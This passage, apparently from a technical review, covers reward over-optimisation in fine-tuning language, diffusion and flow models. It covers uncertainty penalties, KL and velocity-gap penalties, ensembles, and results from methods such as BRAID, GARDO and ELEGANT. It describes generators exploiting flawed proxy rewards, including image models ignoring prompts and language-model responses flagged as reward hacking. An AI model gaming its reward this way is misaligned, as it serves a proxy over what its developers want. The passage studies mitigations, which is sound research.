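The trained generator's own outputs do not appear on the right-hand side. Even if the reward model is badly wrong on strange outputs, the bound stays small as long as g covers those errors and the target avoids such outputs. Adding beta × KL(target‖q) turns this into a bound on true reward alone. In the example, for a target that always returns the middle output, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.62, and the actual shortfall is 0.065.

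Uehara and colleagues also express the bound through coverage. The average of g over the target's outputs is at most √C × (root-mean-square g on the labelled data), where C is the target's coverage coefficient relative to those data. They use the largest density ratio, which is never smaller than C. This resembles the average-error bound of 2 × epsilon × √C\* and is no better, since a valid g is at least as large as the error everywhere. But with an error bar for each output, a developer can compare targets by their actual average of g, which may be far below the worst case for their coverage.

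The target can include outputs that the labelled data lack. Suppose some labelled DNA sequences contain motif A and others contain motif B, but none contains both. The density ratio for a sequence with both is infinite. But if the reward is a weighted sum of motif effects, the data determine both weights, and the error bar for the combination is finite. Uehara and colleagues prove a bound of this kind that shrinks as 1/√n for n measurements, and they use it to explain how a generator can beat the best design in its training data. The bound requires the model class to contain the true reward. If A and B interfere, a model that adds their effects will give a wrong prediction with a narrow error bar.

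### Why the KL term remains

Earlier bounds rest on the assumption that the labelled outputs come from the reference model, but in scientific design they often don't. A reference model may have learned from a huge collection of natural sequences, while the laboratory has measured only a small, unrepresentative set. The KL penalty keeps the generator among natural-looking sequences but does not reflect which of them the laboratory has measured, so Uehara and colleagues argue that it cannot replace g.

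The uncertainty term g cannot fully replace the KL penalty either. Researchers estimate g from the labelled data, so it does not use what the reference model has learned about validity. A meaningless sequence may still have familiar features and a small error bar. Uehara and colleagues concede that g partly serves the same purpose as the KL penalty when the reference model can produce all the labelled outputs. A developer could also use the uncertainty to decide which outputs receive the KL penalty, instead of applying both penalties to every output.

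### DNA, RNA and image experiments

Uehara and colleagues' DNA dataset had about 700,000 enhancers, sequences of 200 letters that regulate gene activity, with their measured activity in cell lines. Their RNA dataset had about 300,000 sequences of 50 letters from the region before a gene's coding part, with a measure of how many ribosomes each attracts. They split each dataset at random and trained a gold reward model on one part. They discarded the top 5% of enhancers and the top 40% of RNA sequences from the other part, so the proxy's training data excluded the best designs. With beta = 0.001, both versions of BRAID achieved higher gold rewards than the same fine-tuning without g, and also beat two methods that train or steer a diffusion model towards high-scoring examples. The published results are bar charts without numerical scores.

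For images, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 for aesthetic quality. The proxy was a small network trained on 255,490 images that an existing aesthetic predictor had scored. As the true reward they used that predictor's own score, set to zero whenever a vision-language model could not find the requested object, such as a cat, in the image. They report exact figures for the run without g:

| | mean true reward | images without the object (of 400) | mean score of the other images |
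|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.789 | 0 | 5.79 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.228 | 0 | 6.23 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.870 | 0 | 6.87 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.484 | 50 | 7.41 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.200 | 389 | 7.27 |

(The last column follows from the other two.) By checkpoint 4, the generator had almost stopped responding to the prompt, despite a KL penalty with beta = 1. The paper's charts show BRAID's best checkpoint ahead of this baseline's best.

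These experiments support adding g to a given KL penalty. They don't show that g was necessary, because Uehara and colleagues used the same beta with and without g and did not test whether a larger beta alone would have worked as well. The image task is also an odd test of an error bar, because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt. Much of the failure therefore came from something missing in the reward's definition, which more labelled images would not have revealed.

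Uehara and colleagues also tuned the strength of g. For the sequences, they tried multipliers of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and chose 0.1 by evaluating samples with the gold model. They allowed every method 2,400 such evaluations, so the comparison is fair, but a laboratory would have to make real measurements to tune the strength this way.

### Where the error bars come from

A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, predicts the reward of a new output from measured outputs that resemble it. Its error bar is g(y) = c × √v(y), with

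v(y) = k(y, y) − k(y)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(y)

Here k(y, y) is the output's similarity to itself, k(y) lists its similarities to the measured outputs, K is the matrix of similarities among those outputs, I is the identity matrix and λ reflects the measurement noise. Suppose there is one measured output, every self-similarity is 1 and λ = 0.1. Then √v is 0.30 for the measured output, 0.88 for an output with similarity 0.5 to it, and 1 for an output with similarity 0. Measuring the same output ten times reduces √v to 0.10 for that output but only to 0.87 for the one with similarity 0.5, so more labels for familiar outputs do little to reduce the uncertainty of unfamiliar ones.

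For large neural networks, a developer can treat the last layer's activations as a feature vector f(y) and measure similarity by the product of two such vectors. The formula becomes

v(y) = λ × f(y)ᵀ (FᵀF + λI)⁻¹ f(y)

where the rows of F are the feature vectors of the labelled outputs. The result is large when f(y) points in a direction that few labelled outputs share. The matrix needs computing only once, after which each new output costs one matrix-vector product. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, mention a lightweight method of this type that Zhang and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. It estimates a reward's uncertainty from the last-layer features alone, without a second reward model. The weakness is that the network learned these features from the same labels. If it maps a new kind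 of output onto familiar features, the error bar will be small.

Bootstrapping needs no formula for similarity. The developer trains a reward model on each of several random resamples of the labelled data and uses the lowest prediction as the lower bound, r − g. BRAID used three models for sequences and four for images. This satisfies only a weak version of the theorem's assumption, which requires the lower bound to hold for every valid output at once. If each of three models were independently as likely to overrate an output as to underrate it, all three would overrate it one time in eight, and the bound would then be too high.

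Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalise distance inside the reward model. They train it to compress each response into a short vector that predicts human preferences and retains little else about the text. They then compute the mean m and covariance S of these vectors for the reference model's responses and subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance,

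D(y) = √((s(y) − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s(y) − m))

where s(y) is the vector for response y. This distance counts standard deviations in each direction. A shift of 0.5 adds little if reference responses vary by 1 in that direction, but it amounts to a distance of 5 if they vary by only 0.1. In tests with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking had much larger distances than normal responses.

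Miao and colleagues' formula is close to the last-layer error bar, but it measures how unusual an output is among the reference model's outputs rather than among the labelled data. Their penalty would therefore miss outputs that the reference model often produces but nobody has labelled, a case that BRAID's g handles. The distance is also not in units of reward, so the developer has to choose the multiplier. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism in the compressed space.

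They compared generators trained with this penalty against generators trained on the same reward model with no penalty or with a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the latent-distance version won and lost, as judged by GPT-4. The rest were ties.

| Generator and opponent | helpfulness prompts | harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, no penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
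| Llama2-7B, KL | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 40.6 / 18.6 | 31.5 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B, no penalty | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Mistral-7B, KL | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 | 44.8 / 17.7 | 36.7 / 28.2 |

The latent-distance penalty beat the KL penalty by a wide margin on helpfulness and by a small one on the two safety sets. Its gains over no penalty were small on helpfulness and larger on safety. The KL penalty seems to have achieved most of the same safety improvement but considerably reduced helpfulness.

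### Supported and unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues replace the numerical error bar with a yes-or-no test. They train the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in its training responses. A response counts as unsupported if this model gives any of its tokens a probability below 0.0001.

They first checked whether the test detects unreliable rewards. They paired responses from three ordinary PPO runs with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, then measured how often the proxy and a gold model agreed on which was better. Agreement was 75.91% for pairs with supported responses and 58.10% for pairs with unsupported ones in one run, 71.56% and 62.25% in another, and 74.81% and 59.01% in the third. The test does separate more reliable rewards from less reliable ones, but the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the pairs with supported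 responses.

The penalty acts on the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict the eventual reward of a partly written response. After an unsupported token, the critic's training target becomes a fixed low value, −15 in the experiments. Supported tokens keep their usual target, so the method does not penalise familiar responses just for differing from the reference model's. Dai and colleagues prove that an exact version of the method converges to the generator with the highest learned reward among those that use only supported tokens. The proof therefore offers no protection against errors in the learned reward on supported text.

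The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter generator, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With this method, the gold reward kept rising at all three proxy sizes, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, over-optimised. The method also reached larger KL distances than KL-penalised runs before any decline in gold reward.

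In a separate test without a gold model, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original preference labels and used GPT-4o as the judge. These are the win rates against the initial model:

| Training method | after 79 steps | after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest reward in an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behaviour support | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The learned reward rose in all three cases, so the difference showed only in the judge's evaluations. In another comparison, DPO won 26% of its contests against the behaviour-support method, and the simplified adversarial method of Liu, Lu and colleagues won 30%.

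Thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.000001 worked similarly, but 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement, presumably because a threshold that is too high rejects ordinary text and one that is too low admits unfamiliar text. Dai and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

### Turning a variance into a penalty

Ensembles and Gaussian processes provide a variance, but a variance alone does not determine how much to subtract. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an amount from a game against an adversary. For each output, the developer has a distribution P over its possible true reward. The adversary may replace P with a worse distribution Q but pays beta × KL(Q‖P) for doing so. The output's effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can achieve:

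effective reward = minimum over Q of (mean of r under Q + beta × KL(Q‖P))

This is the KL-penalised objective with the sign of the reward reversed. Its maximum for a reward r is beta × log of the average of exp(r/beta), so replacing r with −r and changing the overall sign gives

effective reward = −beta × log E_P[exp(−r/beta)]

If P is normal with mean mu and standard deviation sigma, the average inside the logarithm is exp(−mu/beta + sigma²/(2 × beta²)), and therefore

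effective reward = mu − sigma²/(2 × beta)

For a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 at beta = 0.1 and 0.25/1 = 0.25 at beta = 0.5, so the uncertainty penalty is stronger when the KL penalty is weaker. For example, an output with this standard deviation might have a mean reward 1 higher than that of an output whose reward is known exactly. If the reference model produces both equally often, the ratio of the uncertain output's probability to the known output's after training is exp(1/beta − 0.125/beta²). The uncertain output is 4.5 times as likely at beta = 0.5 and 7.4 times as likely at beta = 0.25, but at beta = 0.1 the known output is 12 times as likely. Without the variance term, the uncertain output would be 22,026 times as likely at beta = 0.1.

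The general formula includes three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for reward-model ensembles in 2023. If P gives equal weight to each member's score, the effective reward approaches the mean score as beta grows and the lowest score as beta shrinks to zero. The normal formula reproduces their third rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, with the multiple set to 1/(2 × beta). For an ensemble in which four members give an output a score of 2 and one gives it 0, the results are:

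| beta | exact effective reward | mean − variance/(2 × beta) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −2.40 |

At beta = 0.1, the normal formula gives a value far below the score of the most pessimistic ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues show the same effect but still recommend the normal formula as the default, because a small ensemble cannot estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative standard error of √(2/4), or 71%, so a penalty that should be 1.25 could easily come out as 0.4 or 2.1. Reducing that error to 10% would take 201 members.

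Hahami and colleagues present 1/(2 × beta) as a principled default for the weight on sigma², one that removes a tuning parameter. The parameter disappears only because they give the adversary the same coefficient as the KL penalty, which they do "for simplicity". The two coefficients serve different purposes, and the derivation doesn't require them to be equal. Subtracting the uncertainty term is also a choice, made to protect against the worst case. The same paper shows that a Bayesian who treats exp(r/beta) as the likelihood that an output is good, and averages over the uncertain reward, should add sigma²/(2 × beta) instead.

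The formula also doesn't generally give the g that BRAID's theorem needs. The penalty equals sigma/(2 × beta) standard deviations, which for sigma = 0.5 is 2.5 at beta = 0.1 and 0.5 at beta = 0.5. If the normal distribution is correct, an output's true reward is lower than its penalised reward 0.6% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. A developer who wants a real lower bound should fix the number of standard deviations instead of deriving it from beta.

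Variance can also enter as a constraint on how far the generator moves. The inflation of the gain is the sum over outputs of (p(y) − q(y)) × e(y). If the errors e(y) are independent with mean zero and variance sigma²(y), the variance of this sum is

sum over y of (p(y) − q(y))² × sigma²(y)

Training can maximise the learned reward while keeping this quantity below a limit. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to an output with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.0025 to it, compared with 0.0001 for an output with a standard deviation of 0.1. This constraint is more permissive than subtracting g, because independent errors on many outputs partly cancel. If a generator spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 outputs, each with an independent error of 0.5, the error in its mean reward is about 0.016. If all 1,000 outputs share the same error, the error in the mean is still 0.5, so the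 constraint must include the covariances between errors as well as the variances.

### Narrow error bars and shared mistakes

Subtracting too little can be almost as bad as subtracting nothing. In the three-output example at beta = 0.2, the high output's reward is 1.5 too high. If only that output has an error bar, the mean true reward is 0.956 with an error bar of 1.5, 0.747 with 1.0, and 0.538 with 0.5, which is barely above the 0.503 from the KL penalty alone.

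In general, let h(y) be the amount by which the error on output y exceeds g(y), or zero if it doesn't. Repeating the proof adds two terms to the bound, the average of h over the target's outputs and its average over the trained generator's outputs. The second is more dangerous because training searches for outputs with a high r − g, including those whose error bars are most misleadingly narrow. Error bars that hold for 99% of the labelled data may therefore fail much more often on the fine-tuned generator's outputs.

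An ensemble's error bars are too narrow when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five members has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance among the members' predictions then averages 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, but the variance of the error in their mean is 0.21. At beta = 0.1, the formula would subtract 0.25 when it should subtract 1.05. Adding members would not help much, because the shared part of the error doesn't make them disagree.

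Ensemble members share errors that come from wrong labels. In the Sudoku experiment by Pang and colleagues, 500 invalid grids ending in 7 were labelled "valid". Each bootstrap resample would contain about 316 of them, so every member would probably learn to accept such grids. A Gaussian process would have a small variance for these grids because there are plenty of similar training examples. The grids would also pass the behaviour-support test because they resemble the training data. All these methods detect a lack of data rather than errors in it.

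Early studies found this limit. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that pessimistic ensemble rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year for best-of-n sampling and PPO. But they also found that ensemble members can share failures, so ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated.

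Newer results are consistent with this. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the ensembles that over-optimised had members that differed only in their random seed. Miao and colleagues compared all three rules with a common opponent, a generator trained on their own reward model without any penalty. The table shows the opponent's wins minus its losses on helpfulness prompts, in percentage points, so a lower number means a better ensemble.

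| Generator | mean | lowest score | mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 33.9 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 39.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 28.6 | 25.3 |

Compared with the plain mean, taking the lowest score helped with Llama2, made little difference with Llama3 and did clearly worse with the other two. Subtracting the variance never helped by more than a point. The opponent used neither an ensemble nor a penalty, yet it beat all twelve ensemble-trained generators, so in these tests using a better reward model helped more than estimating the uncertainty of a worse one.

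Better calibration could make the variance more useful. Hahami and colleagues note that ordinary preference labels treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference identically, which harms calibration. They recommend training on graded preferences with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. This would help make a reward model's uncertainty estimates more accurate for close comparisons, but it would not correct mistakes that the labellers share. The KL or chi-squared penalty remains useful against those mistakes because it limits how far the generator moves even where every error bar is small.

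## Penalties for diffusion and flow models

To limit how far fine-tuning moves a generator, a developer must compute the distance. This is easy for a language model, which assigns a probability to every token it writes. Diffusion and flow models, which generate images and molecular designs, give no such probability for a finished sample, so developers penalise a substitute for the distance. A penalty coefficient derived from an error bound must match that substitute.

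### From noise to a finished sample

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. A network predicts the mean of the next, slightly cleaner version, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise to that mean. A flow model instead moves smoothly from noise to image. Its network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the current noisy image should move, and the sampler follows these velocities. Time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished sample). *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, which mixes a real sample with noise in the proportions 1 − t and t and trains the network to predict the noise minus the sample.

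In a diffusion model, many sequences of intermediate images can end in the same finished image, and that image's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. No one can compute that sum for a large model. In a deterministic flow, each finished image comes from a single starting noise, and its probability depends on the probability of that noise and on how much the flow stretched or compressed the space around it along the way. Calculating this for every training sample takes too much compute.

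### KL over the denoising steps

The probability of a single diffusion step is easy to compute because the added noise is Gaussian. Suppose the generator and the reference model add noise with the same standard deviation s but predict means that differ by Δ. The KL divergence for that step is |Δ|²/(2s²). Summing this over all steps and averaging over the generator's own runs gives the path KL, which splits into two parts:

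path KL = KL between finished samples + average KL between the two models' paths to the same finished sample

The second part is never negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the KL between finished samples. For example, a sampler might build a single number in two steps, each adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reference model's steps both have mean 0. The table shows three ways a generator could shift these means.

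| shift in step 1 | shift in step 2 | mean of finished number | KL between finished numbers | path KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first two generators produce identical numbers, but the second has twice the path KL. The third produces the same numbers as the reference model but is still penalized for one nat of path KL.

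The bound for sub-Gaussian reward errors, sigma × √(2 KL), still holds if the path KL replaces the KL between the distributions of finished samples, but it is looser. With sigma = 0.3, a path KL of 8 nats gives a bound of 1.2. If the KL between the finished-sample distributions is only 2 nats, using it instead gives a bound of 0.6.

The coefficient of a linear KL penalty also changes, because to match the bound at a given distance it must equal the slope of sigma × √(2 KL) there, which is sigma/√(2 KL). In the example, this is 0.15 for the finished samples and 0.075 for the path. A developer who calculates 0.15 from the finished samples but applies it to the path KL penalises the generator twice as strongly as the path-based bound requires.

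The chi-squared bound is much looser, as it is for long texts. If the shifts do not depend on the noise, the coverage coefficient for whole paths is exp(2 × path KL). At a path KL of 5 nats, this is 22,026, and with an average error epsilon of 0.3 the bound is about 45. A developer who knows only the average error therefore can't get a useful coefficient from the denoising steps.

### The squared gap between velocities

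With a deterministic sampler, the path KL is infinite whenever the two models' velocities differ. Developers therefore add noise to the sampler during training. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) credits this step to Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method that many later ones build on. The change to the sampler is meant to keep the distribution of finished images the same.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, write out the mean and noise of each step. Inserting them into the Gaussian formula gives, for a step of length dt,

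KL of the step = (1 + η²/2)²/(2η²) × (1 − t)/t × |velocity gap|² × dt

where η is a noise level that the developer chooses. The same velocity gap counts 81 times as much at t = 0.1, near the end of sampling, as at t = 0.9. Lowering η from 0.7 to 0.35 nearly triples the path KL, even though neither network has changed.

Many implementations drop the weight and penalise the plain average of |velocity gap|². Some also measure the gap on re-noised finished images instead of along the sampler's path. The result is still a sensible measure of change, but it is no longer in nats, so a coefficient in reward per nat cannot be carried over directly. Passaro and colleagues call the time weighting in such methods heuristic.

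The velocity gap has another interpretation that works without sampling noise. Start both models from the same noise and follow each to its finished image. If the reference model's velocity changes by at most K per unit of distance, the two images end up no further apart than exp(K) times the average velocity gap along the generator's path. Pairing images by their starting noise is one of the pairings that the Wasserstein distance considers, so that distance has the same limit. For a reward error that is Lipschitz with constant L,

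inflation of the gain ≤ L × exp(K) × average velocity gap

In 2025, Fan, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned flow models with Wasserstein regularisation, training each model on its own samples weighted by reward. A developer would need both L and K to set such a penalty from an error bound. L depends on the unknown true reward, and the factor exp(K) rises from 2.7 at K = 1 to 148 at K = 5.

A squared gap also treats every direction of change alike. *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that three fine-tuning methods all made the velocities 5% to 15% longer than the reference model's. If every velocity grows by 10%, the average squared size of the finished sample's values rises by about 20%, which shows up as harsh contrast and oversharpened edges. Shrinking the velocities back to their old length after training did not repair the images.

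Pan and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training:

lambda × max(0, (|v|² − |v_ref|²)/|v_ref|²)

where v and v_ref are the velocities of the generator and the reference model. A 10% stretch gives a value of 0.21 before multiplying by lambda. A sideways change of the same size gives 0.01, although the plain squared gap is the same in both cases. Lambda is a tuning parameter that does not come from any estimate of reward error. The judges of image quality were multimodal language models, which preferred the penalised versions.

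### A test where the true reward was known

In *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe ELEGANT, a method that penalises the path KL. They prove that at the exact optimum, the generator and the reference model have the same distribution of paths to any given finished sample. The path KL then equals the KL between the two models' distributions of finished samples, and the generator's finished samples follow the usual formula q(y) × exp(r(y)/alpha)/Z, where alpha is their penalty coefficient.

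This requires training the starting noise as well as the denoising steps. If some starting points mostly lead to poor samples, the optimal model starts from them less often, and training the denoising steps alone cannot change how often each starting point is used. ELEGANT first estimates how much reward each starting point leads to, then trains a second diffusion process to produce better starting points, and finally trains the denoising steps by differentiating the learned reward through the whole sampling run.

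One of their tasks was to design DNA sequences of eight letters that bind strongly to human transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. The true binding activity was known but hidden from training. The results with alpha = 0.01 were:

| Method | proxy reward | true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Training only the last steps | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Training a random number of steps | 1.0 | 0.77 |
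| Guiding the reference model with the reward's gradient | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without the penalty, the generator returned the same sequence every time, and the reward model overrated it by 0.24. With ELEGANT, the proxy reward was 0.011 lower and the true reward was 0.12 higher. Uehara and colleagues write that ELEGANT can circumvent over-optimisation, but the reward model still overrated its outputs by 0.11. PPO did worse at the same alpha, so the quality of the optimiser mattered as well as the penalty.

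Uehara and colleagues start from the same average error as the chi-squared bound, but they do not use that error to choose alpha. They set alpha by hand, at 0.005 or 0.01 for DNA and 0.1 for a protein task.

A run on the DNA task with alpha = 0.005 had a reported KL term of 82. There are only 65,536 possible eight-letter sequences, so if the reference model produced them all equally often, the KL between any generator's finished sequences and the reference model's could be at most 11.1 nats. The actual reference model was not exactly uniform, and the reported figure may leave out the factor of one half in the Gaussian formula. Even so, the path KL was probably several times the KL between the finished sequences, and an error bound computed from it would have been far too cautious.

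### What a heavy penalty costs

Most experiments since then have used text-to-image models, especially Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Two common reward functions are GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, and a text-rendering reward, which compares the words in the image with those in the prompt. Both ignore most of what makes an image good, so their error comes mainly from what they leave out, and more labels would not reduce it. To detect the resulting loss of quality, researchers score the images with reward models trained on human preferences, such as PickScore, ImageReward and HPS.

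Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several images for each prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and usually divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. This division changes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. If a prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, the division makes reward differences 20 times larger, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient, beta, by 20. To compensate, a beta of 0.01 derived in the reward's own units would have to become 0.2 for that prompt and 0.02 for a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5.

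Wang and colleagues claim that a heavy KL penalty can slow the improvement of true quality as well as of the proxy. They do not test this, because their own runs use no KL penalty. Evidence for it comes from He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, who trained a model to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for 10 or 11. Counting accuracy is close to a true reward for this narrow task. After 2,000 steps it was:

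| Training | 1 to 9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, beta = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, beta = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly hindered learning of a skill that the reference model lacked. The weaker one reduced performance considerably on familiar counts but barely on new ones. Both results were measured at a fixed number of steps, so they don't rule out a penalised run catching up later. Flow-GRPO reports the same GenEval score of 0.95 with and without a KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty mainly slows training.

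Wang and colleagues try to prevent over-optimisation without a reference penalty, by correcting the limit on each update. PPO and GRPO stop raising a step's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the previous version of the model passes a ceiling. In a flow model, the average logarithm of this ratio is minus the KL divergence of the step, so the ratios tend to fall below 1, where the ceiling has no effect. In the Flow-GRPO run that Wang and colleagues examined, the ceiling stopped no updates to high-reward steps. They add the KL divergence to the logarithm to bring its average to zero, rescale the result so that it varies by a similar amount at every step, and even out the size of the gradients.

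Quality here is the average score from three other reward models, scaled so that the untrained model scores 1. On Stable Diffusion, the repair raised this average from 0.88 to 0.99 when the training reward was text rendering and from 0.84 to 0.89 when it was GenEval, at similar proxy scores. People who compared 100 pairs of images for each task also preferred the repaired version. But the GenEval average is still below 1, so by this measure training made the images worse.

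Other reward models can also miss the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained plain Flow-GRPO on PickScore, the average score rose to 1.16, but the model generated nearly identical faces from different random seeds and distorted people's bodies.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

He and colleagues argue that only images with misleading scores need a penalty. BRAID lowers the reward of every output by an error bar. GARDO uses a measure of uncertainty to decide which images receive the KL penalty at all:

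U(x) = share of the batch that x beats on the proxy reward − average share that x beats on two other reward models

GARDO scores each image with the proxy and two other models, ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic quality, whose scores the generator does not train on. U is the share of the batch that an image beats on the proxy minus the average share it beats on the other two models. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two has U = 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty, with beta = 0.04, to roughly the 10% of images with the highest U and does not penalize the rest.

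The gate estimates where the reward is wrong, but the strength of the penalty, beta, is fixed. U compares ranks, so it does not measure the size of the error in units of reward. If all three models overrate the same kind of image, U is small and the image is not penalized.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps, so the total distance from the original reference model has no limit. If a Gaussian's mean keeps moving in the same direction, ten stages of 0.5 nats each leave it 50 nats from where it started, because KL grows with the square of the shift. A bound based on the original reference model's outputs would soon be too loose to be useful. A third component multiplies the above-average rewards in each group by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so good images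 count for more if they are also unusual.

The table shows runs of 2,000 steps with GenEval as the training reward. It leaves out ImageReward and the aesthetic score because GARDO uses both in its gate, so they are not independent metrics.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
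| GRPO, beta = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

(The run with beta = 0.01 also omitted the division by the standard deviation. Without a penalty, this change alone raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.)

GARDO matches the unpenalised run's GenEval score and avoids most of that run's loss in quality. But on both PickScore and HPSv3, it scores below the reference model, while the uniformly penalised run scores above the reference model. GARDO is the better choice if training time is short and GenEval matters most. Its result was better on text rendering, where it scored 0.92 after 600 steps, compared with 0.86 for the uniform penalty, with HPSv3 scores of 9.75 and 9.89 respectively.

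### A penalty that rises with the score

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity as DPO, in which the reward equals beta × log w plus a constant for each prompt. The method subtracts from each side its average over a group of images for the same prompt, which removes the constant. It then trains the generator so that its centred values of beta × log w match the centred rewards. Because log w is intractable, the method estimates it from how much better the generator predicts the velocity for a noised copy of the image than an older version of itself does.

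The older version moves along with training, so it cannot prevent a slow drift. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a penalty tied to the original model:

beta × raw reward × |generator's velocity − guided reference velocity|²

The raw reward lies between 0 and 1, so an image that scores 0.9 receives nine times the penalty of one that scores 0.1 at the same velocity gap. Low-scoring images can change quickly, while high-scoring ones have to stay closer to the original model because the generator may be exploiting a flaw there. The score is only a crude sign of error, since the formula penalises a deserved high score as much as an undeserved one.

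"Guided" refers to classifier-free guidance, a common sampling method that amplifies the difference between the velocities with and without the prompt. Guided images are usually better, so Zhu and colleagues use them as the anchor. The generator runs without guidance, so the penalty is not zero at the start and by itself pulls the generator towards the guided model. An error estimate for this penalty would also have to come from guided images.

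Zhu and colleagues compared the method with published and rerun baselines. They measured the preference scores on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts.

| Training | GenEval | ImageReward | PickScore | text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.63 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL | 0.95 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
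| Flow-GRPO, KL | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| Centred reward distillation | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

(The first three columns are for models trained on GenEval, the last three for models trained on text rendering.)

The new method avoids the collapse of DiffusionNFT, a fast method from the same family, and trains faster than Flow-GRPO. Its images are about as good as those from Flow-GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, but it renders text slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues tuned beta by comparing training curves and looking at images. A larger beta slowed learning but usually gave better-looking images. When they let the older version follow the generator too quickly, the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds.

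### Penalties on the whole set of outputs

The forward KL divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over the reference distribution instead of over the generator's outputs. Passaro and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues, data-regularised RL, which uses this divergence with real data, or samples from the pretrained model, in the role of q:

maximise: average reward over the generator's outputs − beta × KL(data‖generator)

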